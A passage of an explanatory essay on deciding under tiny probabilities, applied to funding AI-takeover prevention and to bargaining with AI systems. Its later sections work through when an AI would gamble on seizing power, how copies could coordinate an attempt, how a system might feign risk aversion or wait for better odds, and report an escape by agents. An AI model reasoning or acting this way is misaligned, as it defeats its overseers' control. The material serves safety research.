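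Now suppose somebody offers the charity a contract before the government decides. The contract commits the charity to saving 99 people for certain if the government approves the project. The charity signs because it knows that it would otherwise choose the long shot, which it currently thinks is worthless. Yet it could have refused the contract, waited for approval and saved 100 people for certain.

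The charity gets into this position because tail discounting violates independence, the principle that someone who prefers one gamble to another should still prefer it when both depend on the same earlier event. Kosonen considers the resulting money pump a particularly difficult challenge for people who discount small probabilities. The charity could avoid the money pump by deciding in advance to save the 100 people and keeping to that plan. But after approval it would have to turn down an option it then thought was 90 times better, only because it used to think differently.

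### Putting a ceiling on utility

Someone who accepts bounded utility keeps every probability but limits how good or bad an outcome can be. Many economists and philosophers adopt a limit to avoid the St Petersburg puzzle, and Kosonen argues that the standard axioms of expected utility theory require one.

For example, the fund could give saving n lives a utility of

n/(n + k),

where k is 10 billion. The first lives add utility at a rate of about one ten-billionth each. Saving 10 billion people has a utility of one half, and no number of lives has a utility above 1. Option A then has a utility of about 0.000025. Option B has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a utility just below 1, so its expected utility is about 0.00001. The fund would choose Option A, and it would do so even if trillions of times as many people might live in the future.

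The choice depends on k, which sets how quickly the fund approaches the ceiling. Option B is better if k is more than about 25 billion, but the theory gives no way to determine k. The fund could therefore choose a value of k that favors the option it already preferred.

The calculation also assumes that the fund applies the ceiling to the lives it saves. It could instead apply the same formula to everyone who will live from now on. If humanity survives and 10 quadrillion people live, total utility is already within about one millionth of the ceiling, so saving 250,000 people through Option A adds almost nothing. It adds much more if humanity dies out. With a baseline risk of 10 percent, Option A therefore has an expected utility of at most 0.0000025, a quarter of Option B's 0.00001. The fund would choose Option A only if the baseline risk were above 40 percent. Tarsney describes the general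 pattern: someone with bounded utility who thinks extinction is unlikely, and that the future will otherwise be very good, may strongly prefer a tiny reduction in the risk to a certain benefit for people alive today.

A ceiling also makes people extremely cautious when things are going well. With k still at 10 billion, a future containing a trillion lives has a utility of 0.9901. The fund would choose it over a gamble with a 99 percent chance of any larger number of lives and a 1 percent chance of none. If utility also has a floor, people close to it will take very bad odds to escape.

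Kosonen objects that a ceiling can favour options that are better for no one and worse for some, if the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare. Suppose 8 billion people are in danger and the fund can choose between two rescue plans, each of which depends on a fair coin toss. The first plan saves everyone on heads and no one on tails. The second saves one half of the people on heads and the other half on tails.

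| | Each person's chance of rescue | Number saved | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 50% | 8 billion or none | 0.22 |
| One half or the other | 50% | 4 billion either way | 0.29 |

Every person has the same chance under both plans, but the fund prefers the second. It would prefer the second plan even if that plan gave a million people in one of the halves no chance of rescue. The fund would then make those million people worse off without improving anyone's chances.

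Many people would choose the second plan anyway, because it guarantees that humanity survives. Tarsney's story about the two spacecraft supports a similar preference. But the fund would rank the plans the same way if another billion people were safe whatever happened, and humanity's survival was therefore not at stake. It would then be harder to explain to the million people why they should lose their chance of rescue.

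### Giving worse outcomes more weight

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists risk aversion as another major challenge to expected utility theory. A fund with bounded utility can be risk-averse, but only because it values extra lives less as the total grows. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows a person to value every life equally and still give more weight to worse possible outcomes.

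The calculation begins with the utility of the worst outcome. The person then adds the improvement from each better outcome, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. In ordinary expected utility, the weight is the probability p, but a cautious person might use p². An even chance of saving 100 people would then be worth 25 lives instead of 50.

Caution of this kind makes preventing a rare disaster more attractive. If q is the probability of extinction, the probability of survival is 1 − q and its weight is (1 − q)². Lowering q by a small amount d raises this weight by about 2(1 − q)d, which is nearly 2d when q is small. The reduction therefore counts for about twice as much as in an ordinary calculation. The table includes only the 8.2 billion people alive today, because the fund already prefers Option B if all future people count.

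| Baseline risk | Effective weight on Option B's change | Option B's value in lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.98 | 162,000 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 148,000 |
| 50% | 1 | 82,000 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 16,400 |

Option A is still worth 250,000 lives, because it adds them whether or not there is a takeover. The fund would therefore choose Option A in every row. But with a baseline risk of 1 percent, it would switch to Option B if the money lowered the risk by about 1.5 in 100,000, about half the reduction that an expected-value maximiser would require. On Buchak's theory, then, caution narrows the gap in value between the two options, although critics who call spending on takeover risk reckless sometimes suggest that a more cautious person would put the money into malaria nets.

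The effect reverses when the disaster is likely. At a baseline of 90 percent, survival is unlikely, and a cautious person gives little weight to improving its chances. Somebody who agrees with Yampolskiy that takeover is almost certain would have very little reason to fund Option B under this rule. The weighting would also work against Option B if the fund applied it only to the lives saved. The fund would then square the probability of 1 in 100,000 and value Option B at 0.82 lives. However, Buchak's theory ranks the whole outcomes of an act, so this is not the natural way to use it.

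In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues that people should think of each decision as part of a series. All but the most risk-averse would then want to maximise expected value every time. Suppose a person can save one life for certain or take an even chance of saving three. If they give a probability p the weight p², the gamble is worth 0.75 lives, so they choose the certain option. But over 100 such choices, always gambling would save 150 people on average, and the chance of saving fewer than the 100 guaranteed by the certain option would be only about 1 in 2,300. Even a cautious person would probably prefer to gamble every time.

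This argument is strong when applied to a foundation that makes hundreds of independent grants, but much weaker when applied to extinction, because no later success could make up for losing humanity. The fund could also treat its spending on takeover risk as one decision in a long series of good works, but early extinction would end the series before later decisions could balance the loss.

### Ignoring far-fetched possibilities

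Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, compares two offers that each cost the listener some pocket change. In Mugger, a shifty man promises to cast a spell that saves a quadrillion people in another dimension. In Moonshot, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children, and promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would refuse the man's offer but accept the warlord's, even if both had the same expected value.

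No probability threshold can explain this, because both cases could be equally unlikely. Kaczmarek thinks the relevant difference is how much a person would have to change their understanding of the world if the event happened. Ten heads in a row or snow in Los Angeles would be unlikely, but would fit what people already know about coins and weather. A working spell would overturn most of what people believe about physics.

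Kaczmarek first considers a rule that lets people ignore any event far enough from their picture of the world, but the rule works badly when they are unsure which picture is right. Suppose someone has built a device that will destroy the world if one respectable theory of physics is true and do nothing if a rival theory is true, and they think each theory has an even chance. Destruction fits perfectly with the first theory but is outlandish according to the second. If they average across the two theories, destruction might seem far-fetched enough to ignore, even though there is a 50 percent chance that switching on the device would end the world.

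In another of his examples, two opposed theories each have a 49 percent chance of being true, and each makes the other's prediction look absurd. A third theory, with a 2 percent chance, makes a prediction that lies between the other two. That prediction is the least far-fetched on average, so the rule would allow a person to treat it as certain.

Kaczmarek therefore brings probability back in, counting an event as outlandish only if a person hardly believes any of the theories in which it could happen, and those theories together have a tiny probability. He allows people to ignore such events but does not require it. This rule gives the right answer in both examples, but it also needs a threshold for how improbable a theory must be, so someone applying it still has to choose between Buffon's number and Monton's.

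Under this rule, the fund should not ignore an AI takeover. Systems that escape human control would not break any law of nature, and the forecasters who take the possibility seriously use ordinary theories about software, companies and governments. The $1 billion might also help in ordinary ways, such as through research and testing. The fund would therefore go back to comparing expected values and choose Option B. The rule would also give no reason to ignore a project that had only a 1 in 10^20 chance of preventing a takeover, if it worked by equally ordinary means.

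The rule also has trouble with Balfour's story about the pint that might save humanity. The plague and the brewery's unpaid bill are far-fetched, but neither requires magic. Kaczmarek expects that a mugger who keeps raising the offer will eventually have to claim something that contradicts the victim's understanding of the world. Balfour's mugger never has to, because his victim already believes in 10 quadrillion future people.

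The philosopher Martin Smith has made a similar proposal about de minimis risks, which are risks small enough to ignore. He counts a risk as de minimis if the event would be abnormal given the evidence, meaning it would need a special explanation. A winning lottery ticket needs no such explanation, because some ticket had to win, so a person cannot ignore that chance, however small. Snow in Los Angeles might well need one. As Kaczmarek reads him, Smith would allow people to turn down the warlord, which is hard to accept when the price is pocket change and the medicine would save millions of children.

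Smith's test could also let people ignore fairly large risks. Someone who thinks engineers normally keep control of what they build might see a takeover as abnormal, even if other people put its probability at several percent. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment they were supposed to stay in, which makes this view harder to maintain. But deciding whether a takeover would be abnormal is at least as hard as estimating its probability.

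### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

The last rule only forbids choosing an option that another stochastically dominates, as the long shot dominated the safe option in the Egyptology argument. This seems too weak to guide a difficult choice, because on its own the rule allows someone to prefer a 51 percent chance of saving 10 people to a 50 percent chance of saving 1,000.

Tarsney (2019) shows in *Exceeding Expectations* that the rule becomes much stronger when people are unsure how good the rest of the world is. He considers a gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. Neither gambling nor doing nothing dominates the other, because gambling is more likely to save two people and doing nothing is more likely to avoid a death.

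Now suppose the person cares about the total value of the world, including what the gamble does not affect. If the gamble succeeds, it brings the total up to 1,000 lives when the rest of the world is worth 998 or 999. If it fails, it takes the total below 1,000 when the rest of the world is worth exactly 1,000. If the person thinks these three cases are about equally likely, the gamble raises the probability that the total is at least 1,000, because it helps in two of them and harms in only one. The same reasoning applies to every other total, so gambling dominates doing nothing.

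This works if the person's uncertainty is wide and the probability of a total does not fall too quickly as the total becomes very high or very low. Tarsney calculates how close the result comes to expected value when a person is 95 percent sure that the rest of the world is within 500 lives of their best guess. Each gamble in the table has a 50 percent chance of causing one death.

| Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | Chance of success at which expected value favours it | Chance at which it dominates doing nothing |
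|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | 0.3% |

The two rules require nearly the same chance of success for the ordinary gamble, but for the long shot, dominance requires a chance about 12 times higher than the other rule does. Wider uncertainty would also shrink the gap for the long shot.

When a person chooses between saving one life for certain and taking a tiny chance of an astronomical gain, the long shot can dominate only if its probability is above roughly one divided by the spread of their uncertainty, measured in lives. Tarsney treats a billion lives as a cautious minimum for this spread. The uncertainty is large because nobody knows how many people and animals have ever lived, whether their lives were good on balance, or how many inhabited planets there are beyond the observable universe.

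Option A saves 250,000 lives, so the fund's threshold is roughly 250,000 divided by the spread. If the spread is a billion lives, the threshold is 1 in 4,000, and the fund may choose either option. If the spread is more than about 25 billion lives, Option B dominates and the fund has to choose it. A spread this wide is plausible, since about 100 billion people have lived and the number of animals is far larger and much less certain. But the 25 billion figure assumes that preventing extinction, which Option B has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing, always leads to the astronomical gain. If only one surviving world in 100 would go on to have 10 quadrillion people, the chance of that gain is 1 in 10 million, and the spread would have to be above 2.5 trillion lives for Option B to dominate.

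If the fund counts only people alive today, Option A has the higher expected value, and the same reasoning supports it. With enough uncertainty about the rest of the world, Option A would dominate Option B, since the option with the lower expected value can never dominate. Background uncertainty therefore moves people's choices toward whichever option has the higher expected value.

One objection is that the fund's choice should not depend on how uncertain it is about distant planets or prehistoric fish. This resembles Wilkinson's complaint about having to study ancient Egypt before buying malaria nets. Tarsney answers that the case for avoiding dominated options is much stronger than anyone's intuitions about long shots. If a gamble that looks Pascalian turns out to dominate the alternative, he thinks that is a good reason to take it. His argument requires people to care about the total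 value of the world. A donor who cares only about the lives that her own money saves has no background uncertainty, so the rule leaves her free to choose either option. If the universe is infinite, the totals may also be impossible to compare in the usual way, and Tarsney mostly leaves that problem open.

### The same choice under each rule

Tarsney quotes an argument by Bostrom that is useful for comparing the rules at their limits. Bostrom estimated that a civilisation spread across space could support 10^52 human lives in digital form, and gave this estimate a 1 percent chance of being correct. He concluded that lowering existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point", which is 1 in 10^20, would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. His figures give 10^30 lives, ten billion times as many as he claimed.

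The table assumes a baseline risk of 10 percent and a future of 10^50 lives if humanity survives. "Prevent" means spending the money to lower the risk of a deadly takeover instead of saving 250,000 people for certain. Discounting outcomes means testing the probability of extinction itself, counting all the ways it could happen as one outcome. Discounting changes means testing how much the money changes that probability. The ceilings use the formula above with k set to 10 billion.

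| Rule | Change of 1 in 100 | Change of 1 in 100,000 | Change of 1 in 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Prevent | Prevent | Prevent |
| Discounting outcomes, Buffon's threshold | Prevent | Prevent | Prevent |
| Discounting changes, Buffon's threshold | Prevent | Option A | Option A |
| Discounting changes, Condorcet's or Monton's threshold | Prevent | Prevent | Option A |
| Tail discounting, 1 in 10,000 at each end | Prevent | Prevent | Prevent |
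| Ceiling on the lives the fund saves | Prevent | Option A | Option A |
| Ceiling on all future lives | Prevent | Prevent | Option A |
| Risk-weighted utility, weight p² | Prevent | Prevent | Prevent |
| Ignoring outlandish events (Kaczmarek) | Prevent | Prevent | Prevent, if the means are ordinary |
| Stochastic dominance, spread of 100 billion lives | Prevent | Prevent | Either |

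## When an AI system itself might gamble on a takeover

An AI system with aims of its own could face a version of the fund's problem. It might have a small chance of taking over the world and have to decide whether that chance is worth what it would lose by failing. Whether it tried would depend on which decision rule it followed, and philosophers disagree about how much to spend on prevention because they disagree about the same rules.

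### The break-even probability

Suppose that cooperating with people has a utility of C for the system, a failed takeover has a utility of F, and a successful one has a utility of W. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its expected utility is pW + (1 − p)F. A system that maximises expected utility makes the attempt only if this is greater than C, which means that

p > (C − F)/(W − F).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. If cooperation gives the system nothing it wants, C equals F and the break-even probability is zero. Any chance of success is then worth taking, as in Pascal's wager, even though the prize is finite.

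If cooperation is worth something, the answer depends on how utility rises with resources. In the table, cooperation brings the system 1 unit of resources, failure brings none, and success brings 10^10.

| Utility of x units | Cooperation | Success | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: x | 1 | 10^10 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Logarithmic: ln(1 + x) | 0.69 | 23 | 3% |
| Bounded: x/(1 + x) | 0.5 | Just under 1 | 50% |

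At a 1 percent chance of success, only the linear system would gamble, but at 10 percent the logarithmic one would too. If the prize grew to 10^100 units, the break-even probability would fall to 1 in 10^100 for the linear system and 0.3 percent for the logarithmic one, but it would stay at 50 percent for the bounded one. Even with diminishing returns, then, a large enough prize can justify a gamble with a very low chance of success, unless utility has a ceiling.

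It is unclear whether an advanced AI's utility would have a ceiling. Jake, a philosophy student at Berkeley, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that superintelligent systems will be fanatical because they will be good at choosing means to their ends, which requires maximising expected utility. One commenter replied that they will probably either be fanatical or have bounded utility. The commenter is right, because a system can maximise expected utility perfectly even if its utility is bounded.

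### Paying for cooperation

In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010), Carl Shulman argued that an AI with only a modest chance of defeating humanity has less reason to fight, because it could gain something by cooperating. He suggested that if nobody can build a reliably safe system, people could build one whose demand for resources is easy to satisfy, and credibly promise to make cooperation more rewarding.

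The amount people would have to offer for cooperation to match an attempt at takeover depends on the utility scale. The table shows this amount for the same prize of 10^10 units.

| Chance of a successful takeover | Linear | Logarithmic | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 billion units | 9 units | 0.11 units |
| 50% | 5 billion | 100,000 | 1 |
| 90% | 9 billion | 1 billion | 9 |

Anna Salamon described joint work with Shulman in a talk, *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*. In one example, an AI wants copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. If the maximum is small, a guaranteed trillionth of the universe is enough to reach it, so the AI prefers that to a 10 percent chance of the whole universe. If the maximum is as many copies as the universe can hold, the gamble is worth 100 billion times as much to the AI as the guaranteed trillionth.

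If the maximum is far higher still, the AI might bet everything on discovering new physics. A 1 in 10^20 chance of finding enough resources for 10^200 copies would outweigh anything it could do by ordinary means. But Salamon points out that this Pascalian AI may be fairly cautious about takeover, because controlling more of the universe does not make physics experiments proportionally better. It would prefer a guaranteed trillionth of the universe unless having the whole universe made the discovery more than ten times as likely.

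The research organisation Forethought put a price on cooperation in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill. They recommend training AI systems to value a wealth of w dollars at roughly

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

so that no fortune has a utility above 1. Suppose that such a system has a 50 percent chance of taking over, and thinks there is a 51 percent chance that people will pay what they promise. A promise of x dollars is enough if 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) is greater than 0.5, which makes the price about $394, or around 10 cents a day at a discount rate of 10 percent a year. At the same odds, a system with linear utility would demand about 98 percent of the universe.

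The system's trust in the promise matters more than the size of the payment. If it thought payment was 90 percent likely, about $81 would be enough. If it thought payment was only 49 percent likely, no sum would be enough, because even a 49 percent chance of unlimited wealth is worth less than a 50 percent chance of winning.

Training would not have to produce exactly this scale. A system 10,000 times less risk-averse would be almost indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001, but about $3.94 million would still stop it from gambling on a takeover. A system that is too risk-averse, however, would rather try to steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success than cooperate for a 51 percent chance of $394.

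Forethought also wants to prevent AI systems from taking bigger risks as they get richer. On Forethought's utility scale, adding the same sum to every outcome shrinks all the differences in utility by the same proportion. The system therefore makes the same choices between gambles whether it starts with $1 or $1 million.

### Systems that are easily satisfied

In March 2026, Alex Mallen made a related proposal in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*. Some unintended aims take very little to satisfy. For example, if an AI cared mainly about receiving a high score for its work, developers could simply give it one as long as they did not catch it undermining their control.

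To find out how large a reward is enough, developers would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed reward and, say, a 99 percent chance of the outcome it wants most among those they could easily provide. They would adjust the guaranteed reward until the AI was roughly indifferent between the two. An AI with no other unintended aims would then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success was more than 0.99 times the probability it assigned to the developers keeping their word. If it put that probability at 80 percent, it would need a chance of success above about 79 percent.

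The condition about other aims is demanding. Suppose an AI's utility is x/(1 + x) plus a small linear part, x/10,000. If people give it 99 units, the bounded part reaches 0.99 and the linear part adds only 0.01, so the AI looks almost satisfied. But winning 10^10 units would add a million through the linear part, which lowers the break-even probability from 99 percent to about one in a million. Redwood Research accepts that satisfying an AI's easily satisfied desires could leave its more ambitious ones driving its behavior, and that this might sometimes be a decisive reason not to satisfy them.

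Finding out what an AI wants is also difficult. When Mallen tried the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. In one of two trials it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for completing the task. The experiment could not show whether the model had no hidden desires or treated admitting to them as undesirable.

### Whether training produces the intended attitude

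Nobody can safely train a system on real opportunities to take over the world, so developers would have to train it on small gambles and hope that what it learns generalizes. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on low-stakes choices and tested it on hypothetical ones with astronomical stakes. Training raised the share of safe, cooperative choices from 2.45 percent to between 46 and 67 percent, depending on the method.

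This is a large improvement, but the break-even formula assumes that a system has a stable attitude to risk. A model that picks the safe option two times out of three would still gamble often if it had many opportunities.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) described risk aversion as part of the model's character, using statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They trained four models to behave as if these statements were always in their instructions. When they changed the form of the test, for instance by hiding the choice inside a longer piece of work, the two Qwen models chose as intended in 90 and 95 percent of cases, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained directly on the original test. But on two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better.

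The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question designed to measure the exact degree of risk aversion, and excessive caution could lead a system to steal $10. All four models also showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which Dhoot and colleagues had not intended. That preference might discourage a system from planning a takeover, and Salamon suggested deliberately building AI that cares too much about the next moment to plan one. But the unintended change also shows that training one attitude can change another.

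A system's choices in small gambles may reveal little about its attitude to large ones. Choosing $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 costs $10 in expectation. A system with linear utility would accept that loss if looking cautious raised its chance of winning $10 billion by more than one in a billion. Forethought acknowledges that an ambitious system might pretend to be risk-averse for this reason. It is optimistic mainly because risk aversion is a broad target, since a system could have almost any strange goal and still be safe to bargain with, as long as it was risk-averse about resources.

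### Many copies and repeated chances

Developers can run many copies of the same system. If each copy cares only about its own resources, the break-even calculation applies to each separately, and Forethought recommends paying them all. If the copies care about their combined resources, they may be willing to gamble together when a single copy would not.

Suppose each copy of an AI system has an independent 10 percent chance of taking over, and one success would give all the copies practically everything they value. If 22 copies try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^22, or about 90.2 percent. If the copies think people are only 90 percent likely to keep their promises, they do slightly better by gambling.

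One copy might even attempt a takeover as insurance for the rest. If the others would still be paid after its attempt, the chance that they all end up with nothing would fall from 10 percent to 9 percent. To remove this incentive, people would have to stop paying all the copies whenever any one of them attempted a takeover.

Zhao's argument about a long series of choices can persuade some cautious people to gamble every time. Forethought argues that its utility scale avoids this problem, because a system with this scale that rejects each of several independent gambles also rejects them as a package. The result does not cover the 22 copies, because their payments are not independent. If people break their promise to one copy, they will probably break it to all of them.

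The attempts might not be independent either. The same defence could defeat every copy, and the first failure would warn people about the others. If all the attempts succeed or fail together, 22 copies have the same 10 percent chance as one.

A single system can also get repeated chances over time. It could accept payment while its chance of a successful takeover was 10 percent, then attempt one when the chance reached 95 percent. If it thought people were only 90 percent likely to pay, no promise would prevent the later attempt. Salamon therefore expected bargains to work only in a middle range, where an AI is strong enough to be dangerous but more confident of being paid than of winning. Forethought hopes people could pay AI systems in that range to do safety research, so that later, more powerful systems would not need bribing.

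### Mugging an AI

A system that gambles on tiny chances of an enormous gain is also easy to exploit. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that maximizes the number of paperclips. A stranger claims to control an infinite universe and threatens to destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the AI hands over a few resources. The AI should comply even if it gives the threat a probability of only one in a trillion.

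Promises work equally well, as they did on Pascal in Bostrom's story. Razdan points out in *Bounding the Long Tail* that the exploiter never has to deliver the reward and can use further promises to control the AI's other choices. This works as long as the AI's probability that a promise will be kept falls more slowly than the promised reward grows.

An AI needs a floor on its utility to protect it against threats, as well as a ceiling to protect it against promises. Forethought's scale has no floor if what the AI values can fall below zero. In one example, an AI wants blue paperclips and hates red ones, and applies the same formula to the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red. A score of −10,000 then has a utility of about −2.7 × 10^43. Even a 1 in 10^40 chance of that outcome would matter more to the AI than going from a score of zero to unlimited blue paperclips. This risk-averse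 AI would therefore refuse a long-shot takeover but give in to a threat to make a few thousand red paperclips.

Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI might change its own utility function so that giving in to such threats was no longer worthwhile. If other agents could see the change, they would have less reason to threaten the AI. But the AI would need to distinguish threats from ordinary bargaining, which is hard because bargaining also involves demands, as when a barista withholds a coffee until the customer pays $3.95.

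Razdan instead proposes that an AI ignore any possibility less likely than a serious failure of its own reasoning or senses. For a well-designed system, the chance of such a failure might be 1 in 10 billion, so the system would ignore the paperclip threat. Razdan argues that evidence could never make a less likely possibility worth considering, because a malfunction would always explain the evidence better. This goes too far, because a malfunction could produce countless different experiences. If a stranger's detailed predictions kept coming true, the evidence would favour the stranger's story over a random fault.

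The cut-off also does little to stop an AI from gambling on a takeover. In the example with a prize of 10^10 units, the linear system already declines to gamble on any chance below 1 in 10 billion, so the cut-off changes nothing. To stop the system from gambling on a 1 percent chance, developers would have to set the cut-off above 1 percent. The system would then ignore a 1 in 1,000 chance that a medicine it recommended would kill the patient.

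## Calculating how much prevention is worth

The fund compares Option B with the best other use of its $1 billion. A government considering safety spending usually asks whether the reduction in risk is worth more to its citizens than it costs. Several economists and philosophers have applied this test to AI catastrophes, counting mainly people alive today. They find that prevention is worth large sums, but those sums depend on ordinary rather than tiny probabilities of catastrophe and shrink as the probability falls.

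### The value of a statistical life

Officials base the value of preventing a death on what people will pay to be slightly safer, not on a judgment of what a particular person's life is worth. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that researchers either ask people directly or study their choices, such as how much extra pay they want for a dangerous job or what they spend on smoke alarms. The risks are small, often around 1 in 10,000 a year. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a risk of that size, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This sum is called the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

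If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. The Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from this figure in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). The $100,000 is more than a year's income per person in the United States, about $85,000, but it protects several decades of life. Spread over 10 to 20 years, it comes to between 6 and 12 percent of income a year.

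The same method gives a value for Option B. The table includes only the 330 million people in the United States and leaves out any delay before the benefit arrives.

| Reduction in the probability of a deadly takeover | Expected American lives saved | Value at $10 million a life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 3,300 | $33 billion |
| 1 in 3.3 million | 100 | $1 billion |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.03 | $330,000 |
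| 1 in 10 quadrillion | Almost none | 33 cents |

Option B costs $1 billion and would break even if it reduced the risk by about 1 in 3.3 million, so the US government should be glad to pay for it. If the reduction were only as large as the probability that Pascal gives the mugger's promise in Bostrom's story, it would be worth 33 cents to the whole country combined.

The fund still does better with Option A if it counts only living people. Option B can nonetheless be a good use of public money. It costs about $300,000 per American life saved, which the government accepts because it normally spends up to $10 million to save an American and does not treat malaria nets abroad as the alternative.

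### Jones's choice between consumption and prevention

Jones's model describes a typical person who divides their income, y, between consumption, c, and prevention, x. At the end of a period of perhaps ten years, everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as people spend more on prevention. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y.

Here u(c) is the utility of consumption now, V is the utility of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it for coming later. The best choice is the one where the last dollar spent on prevention does as much good as the last dollar spent on consumption. Jones rearranges this condition as

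s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life,

where s is the share of income that goes to prevention. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 a year each, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

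Effectiveness and risk both change as people spend more, so Jones also solves a fuller version in which money can remove only part of the risk. Each further dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining removable risk.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
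| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

With the baseline inputs, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP on prevention every year, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If the initial risk is 0.5 percent, the best share is 8.3 percent. Both calculations leave out the value of future generations. Including one future generation the size of the present population raises the baseline share to 29.5 percent.

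Better technology can reduce the best share of GDP to spend on prevention. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80 percent of the removable risk instead of 50 percent, the best share falls to 12.5 percent, because it takes less money to remove most of that risk. If it would remove only 20 percent, the best share falls to 7.2 percent, because the same money removes less risk.

At a risk of 0.1 percent, with the other inputs unchanged, the best amount to spend is zero, because even the first dollar of prevention would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety. In the baseline model, spending is worthwhile only when the risk is above about 0.24 percent. Extinction is just as bad at 0.1 percent as at 1 percent, so its severity alone does not determine whether prevention is worth funding.

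Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The best amount to spend on prevention averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. The average is not a recommended budget, since a government has to choose one amount before it knows which inputs are right.

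Jones's 1 percent includes both the risk of takeover and the risk that people misuse AI, for example by designing a virus far deadlier than smallpox. If misuse accounted for half of the total, and spending on preventing takeover did not reduce misuse, the calculation for takeover alone would start from 0.5 percent. Jones also assumes that AI will be developed, so the model leaves out Bostrom's argument for accepting some risk to get longer lives sooner.

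### Counting all ten years of spending

The model's percentages are hard to reconcile with Jones's starting figure of $100,000. Someone with an income of $85,000 who paid 15.8 percent of it each year would spend about $134,000 over ten years. In return, their risk of death would fall by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life, and even removing the whole 1 percent risk would be worth only $100,000.

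The mismatch comes from the units. The model measures the value of life in single years of consumption and counts the safety that ten years of payments would buy, but it subtracts the cost of only one year. Counting all ten years of payments makes prevention ten times as expensive, so each of Jones's results then applies to a risk ten times as high.

| Risk if nobody spends anything | Best yearly share of GDP in Jones's model | Best share when all ten years of cost count |
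|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

With this correction, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent, as many people in the field do, should still spend an enormous amount, while someone who puts it at 1 percent should spend nothing unless prevention works better than the baseline assumes. The simulation's average of 8.1 percent is also too high, for the same reason.

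### Whether money buys safety at this rate

Jones's assumption about effectiveness is a guess, and in one respect a very pessimistic one. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP would remove only a quarter of the risk. US GDP is about $31 trillion, based on a figure in Gilson's (2026) interview with Jones, so at that rate $1 billion removes about 0.001 percent of the risk. For Option B, Kosonen assumes that the same sum removes 1 percent, roughly 900 times as much.

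The first billion dollars could well achieve more than the model assumes, because people can start with the cheapest and most promising work. On Kosonen's figures, which start from a risk of 0.1 percent, the first billion would buy safety worth $33 billion to Americans. The model's result of zero at that risk therefore shows only that a small risk does not justify unlimited spending on prevention, and is not a reason to cancel a modest research programme.

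A government could not turn $310 billion a year into useful research at once, because it would run out of trained people and good projects long before it spent the money. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 400 people worldwide were working on AI alignment in 2022, though the field has grown since.

Some of the most effective measures might be policies rather than research. Jones told Gilson that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company keeps racing because slowing down alone would not make the world much safer. He suggested a tax on the chips used for AI, with the revenue going to safety research, and international agreements like those that control nuclear weapons. A formula that assumes each dollar buys a fixed amount of safety describes such an agreement poorly, because its main cost might be slower economic growth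 and its success would depend on whether other countries complied.

### A cost-benefit case for governments

Shulman and Thornley avoid a general formula and examine a particular package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They use the method that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution:

1. The package costs less than $400 billion over ten years. It lowers the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points.
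2. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in every nine. Each American's risk of death therefore falls by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
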